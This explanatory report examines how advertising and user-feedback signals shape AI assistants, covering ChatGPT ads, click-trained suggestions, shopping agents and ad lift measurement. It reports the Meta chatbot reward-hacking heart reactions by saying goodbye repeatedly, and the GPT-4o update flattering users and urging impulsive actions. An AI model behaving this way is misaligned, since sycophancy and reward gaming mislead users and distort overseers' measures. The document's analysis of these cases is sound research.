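Conversion-optimized campaigns are meant to find people likely to take an action the advertiser wants, such as making a purchase. The advertiser picks one such action and sets the most it would bid for it. According to OpenAI's *Conversion-optimized Campaigns*, the system then uses the "predicted conversion likelihood" to set its bid in each auction. If it multiplied the advertiser's limit by that likelihood, a $60 limit per purchase would lead to a bid of $1.20 for a click with a 2% chance of a sale and $6 for one with a 10% chance.

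OpenAI charges for clicks or impressions in its conversion campaigns, whether or not a sale follows, although MediaPost's *OpenAI Betas Conversion Campaigns* relayed a description of them as a way to pay only when someone buys. The trade press also gives different dates. PPC Land reported a start on 5 June, while AdNews' *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Ads* (2026) listed the campaigns among new features in August.

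These campaigns direct ads towards people who are already likely to buy. Anyone who trained a writing model on the resulting sales records would have to correct for this targeting, as they would with sales records from Meta's delivery system.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT about a week of hill walking, clicks the Fellmark ad below the answer and buys boots two days later. OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement* describes how OpenAI learns about the sale.

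1. OpenAI adds a code for the click, called `oppref`, to the web address that the ad opens.
2. The OpenAI Pixel, a piece of code that Fellmark has installed on its website, saves `oppref` in a cookie in the person's browser.
3. When the person buys the boots, the Pixel reports the purchase together with the code. Fellmark's own server can report it too, and a shared event number lets OpenAI count the two reports as one sale.
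4. OpenAI checks that the purchase is the kind of event the campaign is meant to produce and that it came soon enough after the click.
5. Ads Manager adds one conversion to Fellmark's totals. Fellmark doesn't see the conversation about hill walking.
6. The purchase becomes available for what OpenAI calls "optimization", which includes predicting who else is likely to buy.

Sometimes the code goes missing, for example when a person clicks on a phone and buys on a laptop. The Pixel can then use contact details from forms on the shop's website. It scrambles an email address before sending it. The same address always produces the same scrambled text, so two companies can match their records without exchanging the address. OpenAI made this the default for existing Pixels from 17 August, according to PPC Land (2026). If no match is possible, OpenAI may estimate from general patterns whether an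 ad deserves credit, and advertisers' totals can include these estimates.

Public information ends at the sixth step. In its two guides to conversions, OpenAI doesn't explain which model learns from the purchase, whether Fellmark's sales also improve predictions for its rivals, or how long OpenAI keeps the record. Users can delete their "ads data", which OpenAI removes within 30 days. But OpenAI describes this data as a history of ads and a list of topics, so it is unclear whether the data includes purchases reported by shops.

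The record also doesn't show that the ad caused the sale. Advertisers who pay by impression can get credit for later sales to people who saw an ad but didn't click it. OpenAI tells advertisers that choosing to pay by the click "will lower your conversions". Some of that drop may come from counting fewer sales rather than making fewer.

### Ads that OpenAI's models write

In July, Ads Manager began offering its first writing tool, which drafted an ad from the business's website and campaign settings. The advertiser decided whether to run it. Search Engine Land quotes the tool's instructions: "Review, edit as needed, and activate when you're ready."

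On 16 September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced that advertisers could create ads with a few prompts in ChatGPT Work, and that Ads Manager would get more AI tools. The Korean news site inews24 (2026) reported that these tools suggest text and pictures from a web address or a stated goal, translate the text and adapt it to a user's conversation.

Six weeks later, OpenAI made adaptation the default. It emailed advertisers that "creative enhancements" would start on 30 October for new and existing self-service campaigns unless they opted out. *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Enabling Creative Enhancements* (Schwartz, 2026) published the email. The system may write new headlines and descriptions, translate them, resize pictures and send people to a different page of the advertiser's site. It can prepare versions in advance or write them during the conversation. *ChatGPT Ads Turns On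 Automatic Ad Changes By Default* (Southern, 2026) confirmed the change on the day it took effect.

Fellmark might supply the headline "Waterproof walking boots". Someone planning an October trip could see "Dry feet on wet October hills", and someone worried about blisters could see a line about padding. Neither line would need Fellmark's approval, because the new versions can run "without requiring you to review or approve each version".

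That removes a safeguard that Meta's Text Generation had at its launch, when advertisers chose which suggestions to use. OpenAI says it bases the rewrites on the existing ad and landing page, which should limit invented claims but may not prevent them, since Microsoft's model also worked from landing pages and still learned to add unsupported claims. In its guide to creating ads, OpenAI asks for accurate messages and warns that it may reject misleading ads, and users can report ads they think are misleading. The email doesn't mention a separate accuracy check on each rewritten version. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) notes that not all advertisers are comfortable with so much automated control.

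It is also unclear whether the rewriting model learns from clicks. OpenAI tells advertisers that the changes help improve performance, but a model could improve performance without training on clicks, by reading the conversation and mentioning what the person cares about. The email doesn't explain how OpenAI trained the model or how it compares versions.

OpenAI does have suitable data for training a writing model. Its guide asks advertisers for "a high volume and diverse set of ads", with several texts for each product that take different angles, so that the system can find more conversations where an ad is relevant. According to Digiday, there is also a commercial reason to want more versions, because they give a platform more signals for its auction and ultimately more revenue. Meta built AdLlama's preference pairs from similar data. But having the data isn't evidence that OpenAI trains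 a writing model on it.

In an early test, OpenAI also chose the wording of buttons on some ads, such as "Shop Now" or "Learn More". PPC Land reports that OpenAI chose wording to fit the ad and the page it linked to.

### Sponsored Agents

OpenAI is testing Sponsored Agents with selected advertisers in the United States. After clicking an ad, a user can start a separate, labeled chat with an agent that the business sponsors, explain what they need, ask questions and follow a link to the business's website. OpenAI describes these chats as "distinct from ChatGPT's independent answers", according to *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026).

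The user knows that the agent is there to sell, unlike most readers in the ebook experiment by Salvi and colleagues. The user has also chosen to consult the seller, for example by asking Fellmark's agent whether they need new boots.

Businesses can build, test and publish an agent themselves, as the list of guides in OpenAI's *Campaign setup* shows. The chats could produce detailed data, because they record what a customer asked, what the agent replied and whether the customer followed the link. The sales chatbot Javo learned from such records. Schwartz's article quotes OpenAI on the labels and the separation, but doesn't cover which model writes the replies or whether it learns from sales.

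### What OpenAI promises about answers

OpenAI's commitments come mainly from its January principles and from *Ads in ChatGPT*, its list of questions and answers for users.

| Subject | OpenAI's words | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." | Whether data from ads can train the chat model for other purposes |
| Technology | "Ads run on separate systems from our chat model" | Whether records can pass from one system to the other |
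| Privacy | "we never sell your data to advertisers" | What OpenAI does with the data itself |
| Time | "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." | Other measures of use, such as how often people return |
| Revenue | "We prioritize user trust and user experience over revenue." | How OpenAI decides when the two conflict |

The promise about answers matters most here. OpenAI adds that it optimizes answers to be most helpful to the user, and that advertising never drives them. Training ChatGPT to earn money from ads, as Alibaba's researchers did with their prototype, LLM-Auction, would break that promise.

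Other uses are harder to classify. For example, OpenAI could train the chat model on ad clicks to recognize when a person wants to buy something, and argue that this makes its answers more helpful. OpenAI does not mention training the chat model on ad clicks or purchases in the principles, the answers for users or the guides to conversion campaigns, but this omission is not evidence that it trains the model this way.

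Two of OpenAI's commitments about ads do not rule out training on ad interactions, though they are easy to mistake for a ban. OpenAI says that viewing, clicking or hiding an ad does not add anything to a user's ChatGPT memory. Memory stores information about one person, so this commitment does not cover training, which changes a model for everyone. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT can't see the ads by default. But if a user chooses "Ask ChatGPT" on an ad, the ad enters an ordinary conversation, which ChatGPT may refer to in later chats if the user's settings allow it.

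Press accounts of OpenAI's privacy policy add little on this point. Search Engine Land reports that OpenAI may personalize ads with signals that stay within ChatGPT, such as the current chat or reactions to ads. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* explains that OpenAI also counts views and taps to judge how well the ads work.

The Keyword, a marketing news site, interprets the policy as also letting "limited user identifiers flow out to ad partners". This may confuse ads inside ChatGPT with OpenAI's ads for its own products on other websites. OpenAI says in a help page that it shares identifiers with marketing partners for its own ads. Fellmark, an advertiser inside ChatGPT, would receive only totals, plus any messages that people chose to send it.

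### Doubts about the separation

Critics doubt that the promises will last. When OpenAI published its principles, one commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, wrote that they sounded "exactly like what Google used to say about search results". Google also began with a few ads, clearly separated from the results. OpenAI says that the independence of ChatGPT's answers "will always remain true", and that its long-term focus is on products people value enough to pay for, with ads as one of several sources of income.

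The worry applies even if no one at OpenAI wants to deceive users. The ad system matches ads to the conversation, including ChatGPT's replies. An answer that compares three pairs of boots gives it more to match ads to than one that advises waterproofing the old pair. A chat model could therefore raise ad revenue just by talking more about things to buy, without favoring any advertiser. OpenAI's promise to optimize answers only for helpfulness covers this case, but outsiders can't check whether OpenAI keeps it.

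OpenAI reported in March that ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed them, but it gave no figures. These measures can show whether people are annoyed by an ad below the answer, but they are poorly suited to detecting bias in the answer itself, because most readers in the ebook experiment missed that kind of bias.

Advertisers can't easily check either. In *ChatGPT ads already drive over 1% of BestMoney owner's finance conversions* (Constantin, 2026), Hila Gil-Dotan, marketing chief of Natural Intelligence, says the company gets more than 1% of its finance conversions from ChatGPT ads. Natural Intelligence runs the comparison site BestMoney. Gil-Dotan also cites independent studies in which an advertiser appeared in ChatGPT's own answer only about 5% of the time. This suggests buying an ad doesn't guarantee a recommendation, but it doesn't show whether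 the ad makes one more or less likely. Gil-Dotan says there is no shared data on how often ChatGPT recommends a brand.

Researchers could collect such data by asking ChatGPT the same shopping questions every week. Comparing answers on the free plan with those on the more expensive plans, which have no ads, would show whether ads change answers as ChatGPT writes them. This comparison could miss an effect of training, since the same model may serve both groups. A better test for a training effect would be to track how often ChatGPT recommends brands before and after they start advertising, and compare them with similar brands that never advertise.

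### Other companies' assistants

Google has shown ads with the AI-generated answers in its search engine since 2024. Its executives said in December 2025 and January 2026 that they had no plans for ads in Gemini, its separate assistant. Those statements described only their plans at the time and were weaker than OpenAI's promise about answers.

In October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to help select the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram, though not in every country. Someone who chats about hill walking might then see an ad for boots on Instagram. Using conversations this way doesn't by itself change what Meta AI tells people.

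Microsoft has run ads in its chatbot the longest of the five. It began in 2023, when the product was still called Bing Chat, and continued after renaming it Copilot.

Amazon places ads in the replies of its voice assistant, Alexa+. According to Amazon Ads, when a customer asks for a film to watch, the response can include sponsored tiles for titles on Prime Video. These ads are closer to the recommendation than OpenAI's, which appear in a box below the answer. Amazon also sells AI tools that make ads and set up campaigns.

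Anthropic took the opposite position in February 2026, saying that Claude would remain free of ads and that advertisers would not influence its answers. An assistant without ads produces no ad clicks to learn from, but its users still follow links, rate answers and decide whether to come back.

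## Assistants trained on their own users' clicks and reactions

Several companies have described training assistants, or features inside them, on users' ratings, emoji reactions and clicks on suggested questions.

Advertising could influence a general-purpose assistant in three ways. Engineers could adopt advertising's method of training on what people do instead of on paid raters' judgments. They could train the assistant on records of ad clicks and purchases. Or they could take a model trained to sell and reuse its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, in an assistant that answers general questions. Each of these needs its own evidence, because a company can, for example, train on thumbs-up ratings without using any ad records.

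### Hearts on Meta AI

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose chatbot, can press and hold an answer to add a heart, or "love reaction". In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues, all researchers at Meta, trained versions of the chatbot to earn more of these reactions.

They chose hearts partly because hearts were linked to retention. If the share of a new user's first-day answers with hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The figure for thumbs-up ratings was 5%. Hearts may not cause people to return, since someone who enjoys chatbots is likely both to give hearts and to come back.

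Users give a heart to only about one answer in a thousand. The researchers collected a million answers, 100,000 of them with hearts, and trained a small Llama 3 model to predict the chance of a heart from the conversation. Given one answer with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores because users rarely react warmly to them.

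The chatbot, a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, then trained on three rewards: the predicted chance of a heart, and scores for helpfulness and safety from models trained on annotators' judgments. It wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the best one, with the usual KL penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Han and colleagues made three versions that differed only in the weight given to heart reactions. They randomly assigned Meta AI users to one of the three, with at least a million prompts per version.

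| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts per million prompts | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers to adversarial prompts | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | about 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | about 1,097 (+9.7%) | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | about 1,280 (+28%) | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version clearly earned more hearts. The moderate version's gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent even though one person can write many.

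Only the gaps between reward scores matter, so the researchers' figures of 4% and 16% for the loss of helpfulness mean little. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 gives the baseline's answer a 56% chance of being preferred to the aggressive version's. So the aggressive version gained 280 hearts per million prompts but gave slightly less helpful answers in general.

Part of the gain came from reward hacking. People often add a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data, answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The two trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, mostly when the user's message was unclear. The researchers suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, but did not test this.

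The trained versions also became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues concluded that the reward mainly changed the chatbot's personality. They don't report whether Meta released either trained version to all users.

### How hearts differ from ad clicks

The procedure has the same steps, from reward model to live test, as the one for ad-writing models trained on clicks, such as Meta's AdLlama, but it uses heart reactions instead of clicks. Han and colleagues trace their approach to recommendation systems, including one that Facebook trained on clicks, and don't mention ad writing.

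A heart is better evidence of satisfaction than a click on an ad, because the user reacts after reading the answer, while a person who clicks on an ad hasn't yet seen the page it leads to. The hearts were also only part of the reward, alongside direct measures of helpfulness and safety.

In one respect, hearts are harder to learn from than AdLlama's preference pairs. Each pair compares two texts for the same ad, but each heart belongs to a single answer in a single conversation. If a user writes "thank you, you've been wonderful", almost any polite reply may get a heart. The reward model could learn to score polite farewells highly just because they are common in happy conversations.

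Han and colleagues tested whether the lack of pairs matters by taking a public set of paired answers, keeping one answer from each pair, and labeling it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the full pairs. This probably understates the problem, because each prompt in the test was equally likely to supply a good or a bad answer. The type of conversation therefore could not influence the label, whereas it can with hearts.

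### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. The model also endorsed users' doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

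In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the primary reward, which had kept flattery in check.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone shows ChatGPT a weak plan for a boot shop. An honest answer scores 0.2 higher than a flattering one on the primary reward but 0.5 lower on the ratings reward.

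| Weight on primary reward | Weight on user ratings | Honest answer's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.5 = +0.13 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.01 |

Neither reward has changed its opinion of the two answers, but with the second set of weights, training favors flattery.

OpenAI did not publish the real weights or compare the update with a version trained without the ratings. It described the ratings as "likely amplifying" the problem and said fresher data and changes to memory may also have contributed. The ratings therefore probably contributed, but how much is unknown.

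OpenAI's pre-release tests did not stop the release. A few expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. OpenAI's measures for such tests include thumbs-up ratings, so a model trained to earn approval would probably do well on them even if approval was a flawed reward.

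User reactions can also shape an assistant through the choice of which version to release. If a company builds several versions and releases the one that users rate highest or use most, it selects for those reactions even if none of the versions was trained on them. Han and colleagues similarly recommend using their heart predictor, along with other checks, to block releases likely to earn fewer hearts. The predictor's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot.

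OpenAI promised several changes after the incident:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.
- Problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, could block a release even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try certain models early and comment on them.

OpenAI planned to revise how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it did not promise to stop training on ratings or explain how it would measure long-term satisfaction. Counting how many users return would not necessarily solve the problem, since training on heart reactions made Meta's chatbot overly friendly, and those reactions were also linked to users returning.

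ChatGPT carried no ads until February 2026, so ad clicks had no role in the incident. The incident shows that the method can cause over-optimization in a general-purpose assistant without any advertising data.

### Follow-up questions trained on clicks

Many assistants suggest questions for the user to ask next. After an answer about walking boots, the suggestions might be "How do I renew the waterproofing?" and "Which boots are best for wide feet?" A company can train a model to write suggestions that more people click on.

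Min, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Prompting to Alignment*, did this for the AI assistant in Baidu's search service. A click predictor learned from 14 days of the assistant's records. For features where users can click several suggestions, the reward for a list of three is the chance of at least one click:

reward = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃)

Each *p* is the predicted chance of a click on one suggestion. If all three are 5%, the reward is 14.3%. The researchers paired lists that had high predicted rewards with lists that had low ones, then trained the language model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). They repeated this for several rounds.

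Training directly on clicked and unclicked suggestions had worked poorly. DPO on the raw records for follow-up questions lowered the predicted click rate by 0.5%. The researchers attribute this to noise, because users may ignore a good suggestion for many reasons. The click predictor averages over many such decisions, so its scores were probably more useful for training than individual clicks.

Min and colleagues ran a seven-day live test of three features, comparing each with the model before click training.

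| Feature | Predicted gain in clicks | Live gain in clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Three follow-up questions after an answer | 120% | 63% |
| About eight options for creative writing, such as "shorter" | 56% | 24% |
| One suggested query in the search box | 78% | 42% |

The real gains were large, but only about half as large as predicted. The predictor had learned from clicks on the old model's suggestions, and Min and colleagues note that it was poor at estimating unusually high click rates. Some of the predicted gain was probably over-optimization.

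The trained model also tended to suggest several versions of the same question, and the predictor scored longer questions higher. In *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (2025), the same team found that DPO on predicted clicks lowered a diversity score from 85.6 to 65.7 out of 100. Its full method added preference pairs in which both lists had similar predicted clicks but one was more varied. This raised the score to 86.0 and produced a higher click-through rate (CTR) than plain DPO.

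Removing only the diversity pairs from the full method slightly lowered the CTR. In Baidu's ad-writing system, RELATE, by contrast, rewarding diversity reduced predicted conversions. An ad has to appeal by itself, but a list of suggestions succeeds if one of them suits the user, so three different questions have a better chance than three similar ones.

ByteDance built a similar system, described by Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *From Clicks to Preference*. Because people tend to click the first suggestion they see, the team kept only cases in which the user skipped an earlier suggestion to click a later one, and treated the clicked suggestion as preferred to the skipped one. The system raised the click-through rate by 34% in live tests. Its reward model also estimates the uncertainty of its scores, and training favors suggestions with less uncertain scores.

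Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Query Suggestion via Intent Coverage and Query-Level Credit Assignment*, used a mixed reward for a large assistant at Alibaba:

reward for one suggestion = 0.6 × quality + 0.4 × predicted chance of a click

The quality score is 1 if the suggestion meets every item on a checklist and 0 otherwise. A suggestion that fails the checklist but has a 30% chance of a click gets 0.12, while one that passes with a 5% chance gets 0.62. Lists that cover different needs earn a separate reward.

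In a one-week live test, the system's click-through rate was 16.7% higher than that of the existing model, which was trained with supervised fine-tuning. When the researchers removed the click reward, human judges rated the suggestions lower. Clicks mostly matched quality here, perhaps because a good follow-up question is one the user wants to ask.

In all four papers, the model that writes the suggestions takes the assistant's answer as input. Click training changes that model but not the answer, so part of an assistant can be trained on clicks without training its answers on them.

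The suggestions can still influence what the user reads next. Someone who clicks "Which boots are best for wide feet?" will get an answer about products, while someone who clicks the waterproofing question may learn how to avoid buying any. If the first question got more clicks, training would steer more conversations towards shopping and give an ad system more chances to show ads. None of the four papers uses purchases or advertising revenue as a reward, and none reports whether its suggestions became more commercial.

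AIGQ, a related system at Taobao, writes search suggestions for the shop's homepage and is not part of an assistant. *AIGQ* (2026) describes daily reinforcement learning updates based on clicks. Over a 30-day live test, orders credited to the suggestions rose by 10.31%.

### Assistants that help people shop

Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, answers product questions in Amazon's app and on its website. Amazon asks customers to rate the answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and says it will keep improving its models and "fine-tuning responses". That statement does not specify whether Amazon uses the ratings as a training reward or whether it also trains Rufus on purchases.

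Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that Amazon estimated Rufus would bring in an additional $10 billion in annualized sales. According to eWeek's *Amazon Using AI to Make Shopping ‘Faster and Easier’*, customers who used Rufus during a shopping trip were at least 60% more likely to buy something. Those customers may already have been more likely to buy, and neither figure shows what Amazon trains Rufus to do.

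Researchers at the Chinese shopping site JD.com have described training on real purchases. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, took conversations that ended in a purchase and trained an agent to rank the purchased product highly in its recommendations. The reward depends on the product's position:

reward = 1 ÷ log₂(position + 1)

The agent earns 1 if the purchased product comes first, 0.63 if it comes second and 0.29 if it comes tenth. It earns nothing if the product isn't in the top ten, and loses a point for breaking the required format.

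This reward trains the agent to find what a customer chose. It gives no credit for persuading someone to buy, because the customer in each example had already bought something. But the records reflect the influence of an earlier agent that helped customers choose. If that agent favored expensive boots, some customers will have bought them, and the new agent will learn to recommend them too.

A second stage of training used customers' complaints and corrections. For example, an agent might recommend heavy boots to a customer, who replies that they wanted something light. A copy of the model is given this reply and acts as a teacher. It scores each word of the agent's answers, and training moves the agent towards the teacher's choices. The agent can therefore learn from conversations that don't lead to a purchase.

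The sales chatbot Javo is closer to a seller trained to persuade, although its training rewarded progress towards a sale as well as completed purchases. Only 17.4% of the conversations in Tannenbaum's training collection had a recorded outcome.

In a comparison on 20 websites with human chat staff, 11.26% of the visitors who chatted with Javo went on to buy, book or become a sales lead, versus 11.20% for the staff. Javo cost $0.06 per conversation and the staff $3.40. Auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's messages, compared with 0.56% for a general-purpose model in the same role. Customers returned 4.0% of orders when Javo was available and 4.1% when there was no chatbot. These results come from the company that sells Javo. They suggest that training a chatbot on sales doesn't have to make it less honest if the training also includes examples that forbid invented claims.

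A dialogue system can increase sales without being rewarded for them. In *One Model, Multiple Goals*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained one at ByteDance on rewards such as naturalness, consistency and faithfulness to what the customer had said. They also trained it to recall customers' account details and calculate interest correctly. Conversions were not among the rewards, but they rose by 16.53% in a 14-day live test of sales conversations.

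*RealWorldShop* (2026) likewise rewards a shopping agent for completing tasks and relying on catalog information, and penalizes unsupported claims. Its published reward has no term for purchases. *Optimizing Conversational Product Recommendation via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes rewarding a recommendation agent for conversions, user satisfaction, and following operational guidelines.

### What has reached general-purpose assistants

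The table sorts the findings by route. "Strong" means a company has described the practice in detail or confirmed it directly, and "none" means no public evidence is known.

| Route | Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same method | Meta trained versions of Meta AI on users' hearts | Strong, with a live test; wider release unknown |
| Same method | OpenAI trained a ChatGPT update on users' ratings | Strong for the training; moderate for its role in the flattery |
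| Same method | Baidu, ByteDance and Alibaba trained assistants' suggested questions on clicks | Strong, with live tests; answers unaffected by the training |
| Same method | Amazon trains Rufus on customers' ratings | Weak; Amazon collects ratings but doesn't explain their use |
| Same data | JD.com and Javo trained shopping agents on sales records | Strong for the training; Javo's sales results come from its seller |
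| Same data | A company trained a general-purpose assistant's answers on ad clicks or purchases | None |
| Same weights | Companies turned general-purpose models into ad writers or sales agents | Strong |
| Same weights | A company used a model trained on ads or sales as its general-purpose assistant | None |

The method is also used to train general-purpose assistants, though it may not have come from ad writing. Recommendation systems learned from clicks long before language models wrote ads, and developers of both ad-writing models and chatbots could have taken the idea from recommendation systems.

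Meta and OpenAI both use conversations with their assistants to choose ads. Neither company has described using clicks on those ads to train its assistant to answer users, though OpenAI's promises don't rule out every such use.

Developers have also mostly adapted general-purpose models for commercial use, rather than the reverse. AdLlama began as Llama 2 Chat, and Javo began as Qwen3-32B, an open general-purpose model. Amazon's Rufus, renamed Alexa for Shopping in May 2026, uses several models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Amazon's own Nova models and a custom one. Using Claude in a shop does not by itself change the Claude people use elsewhere.

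Meta's experiment with hearts is a small piece of evidence against the idea that ad-trained models influence assistants. The heart-trained chatbot started from a newer and much larger model than AdLlama did, so Meta did not build it on AdLlama's weights. An ad-trained model could still influence an assistant indirectly, for example if engineers used its writing as training text, but no company has reported doing this.

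Outsiders can't tell from an assistant's answers alone whether it was trained on clicks or purchases. A model that recommends new boots too readily might have learned this from purchases, thumbs-up ratings or the large amount of marketing on the web. Companies could resolve much of the doubt by publishing which signals they use as rewards and which they use to choose between versions of a model, and by stating whether either group includes ad clicks or purchases.

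## How closely clicks and purchases measure persuasion

A reward based on clicks or purchases depends on what people did after seeing a text. To know whether the text persuaded them, a company must also know what they would have done without it or with a different one. The table compares the main systems on the points relevant to this. A "real" score comes from people's recorded actions, and a "predicted" score from a model trained on such records.

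| System | Signal | Score | Texts shown at random in the training data | Who picks the final text | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's search ads | Clicks | Predicted | No | A click predictor | Similarity to the advertiser's ad; penalty for listed claims |
| CREATER (Alibaba) | Clicks | Real | Yes | The platform | Filter and manual check |
| CTOP (Alibaba) | Clicks | Real | Yes | The platform | Prompt against invented offers |
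| AdLlama (Meta) | Clicks | Predicted | Apparently not | The advertiser, then the delivery system | Penalties for length and drift |
| RELATE (Baidu) | Conversions after a click | Predicted | Not reported | Baidu, after automated screening | Rewards for relevance, correctness, low risk and variety |
| TikTok video planner (ByteDance) | Mainly clicks | Predicted | Yes | Not reported | Reward for human standards of quality |
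| Nextdoor's subject lines | Clicks | Predicted | Yes | The reward model | Prompt to stay close to the user's words |
| Yale headline models | Clicks | Real | Yes | Nobody (research only) | Tested reasons why past headlines won |
| Javo sales chatbot | Progress towards a sale | Real | No | The chatbot | Training examples against invented claims |
| El and Zou's sales pitches | Simulated shoppers' votes | Simulated | Not applicable | Nobody (research only) | Prompt to stay true to the description |

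Where the texts were not shown at random, as with AdLlama, the records may mix the effect of the wording with the effect of who saw it. None of these rewards is based on a comparison between people who saw a text and people who saw nothing, or on what real readers believed afterwards.

### More clicks without a change of mind

Suppose a new text raises the boots ad's click-through rate (CTR) from 3.1% to 3.3%, which is 200 extra clicks per 100,000 impressions. The shop could get those clicks in several ways.

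| Change to the ad | Why more people click | What happens to their opinion of the boots |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with "Wait, don't pack yet" | They notice an ad they would have scrolled past | Nothing, until they reach the shop's page |
| Mentions wide feet | People with wide feet see that the ad is for them | They already wanted wide boots and now know who sells them |
| Gives the price and free returns | People looking for boots at that price can tell the offer suits them | They learn a fact but want the same thing as before |
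| Promises a discount that doesn't exist | They expect a bargain | It improves, then falls when they see the real price |

All four changes persuade people only in the sense that the wording caused them to click. The price and the mention of wide feet are also useful to readers. CTOP's winning title for an electric toothbrush, which moved the waterproof rating to the front, probably worked similarly. But none of these changes gives anyone a lasting new reason to want the product.

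Training on purchases instead of clicks would reduce the reward for the empty opening and the false discount, because many of the visitors they attract would leave without buying. It would still reward better matching.

Clicks also miss some persuasion. The ad may convince a reader that the boots last for years, and the reader may then buy a pair in a high-street shop a month later. The record shows an impression without a click, so training treats the ad as a failure.

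### Sales that would have happened anyway

A recorded conversion may be a sale that would have happened without the ad. Suppose the shop selects 200,000 likely buyers and shows a random half of them the ad once.

| | Saw the ad | Did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Clicks on the ad | 3,100 | – |
| Purchases after a click | 62 | – |
| All purchases from the shop | 500 | 470 |

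In the records, 62 sales are attributed to the ad, but it caused only about 30, the difference between 500 and 470. Marketers call the relative increase, here 30 ÷ 470 or 6.4%, the lift. If a click costs $1, the shop has paid $50 for each recorded sale and $103 for each sale that the ad caused. With a profit of $75 per pair, the ad loses money even though it appears profitable.

*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) found this pattern in large field experiments on eBay's search ads. It was clearest for brand keywords, which are searches that include the company's own name. Ads on these searches had no measurable short-term benefit. Somebody who types "eBay" into a search engine is already trying to reach the site, and without the ad can click the free link instead.

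On other searches, the ads did influence new and infrequent customers. But most of the spending went on frequent customers whose purchases the ads didn't affect, so the average return was negative. Estimates made without experiments had put the returns much higher, because people who click on search ads tend to be planning to buy already.

A model trained on recorded conversions could learn to write ads that draw clicks from people who would have bought anyway. Suppose a new text puts the shop's name first, and 20 regular customers who would have typed the shop's address click the ad instead. Purchases after a click rise from 62 to 82, which raises the click-and-conversion rate (CTCVR) by 32%, while total purchases stay at 500. Randomly assigning people to the old and new texts would reveal this only if the shop also counted purchases by people who never clicked. Some of the 9.19% gain in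 CTCVR that Baidu reported for RELATE could come from customers like these.

### What Facebook's experiments found

Gordon and Zettelmeyer (2016) presented 15 randomized experiments on Facebook, each with between 2 million and 150 million users. Code on the advertisers' websites recorded purchases and registrations whether or not the person had clicked an ad. Because people log in to Facebook, the researchers could track the same person across phone and computer.

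Experiments like these are expensive, so Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) tested in *Close Enough?* whether ordinary records could replace them. They tried to reproduce the known results of 663 Facebook experiments by comparing people who saw an ad with people who did not. They had more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user, more than most advertisers can get.

They tried two methods. One compares people who saw the ad with people who didn't but had a similar predicted chance of seeing it. The other uses machine learning to predict both who sees the ad and who buys, then estimates the ad's effect from what those predictions leave unexplained.

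| Outcome | Median lift in the experiments | Median error without the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps towards a purchase | 28% | 115 percentage points |
| Middle steps | 19% | 107 percentage points |
| Purchases and other late steps | 6% | 62 percentage points |

The error for late steps was about ten times the typical effect. An error this large could arise in the boots example, where 0.50% of the likely buyers the platform chose bought after seeing the ad. If 0.30% of the people it did not choose bought, a simple comparison would give a lift of 67%, when the true lift is 6.4%. Gordon and colleagues concluded that such methods may not work until platforms also record details of each ad auction.

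The errors are probably smaller for a model that compares two texts, because the platform's targeting affects both. Even so, when a predictor is trained on ordinary sales records, most of the pattern in its data comes from who the buyers were.

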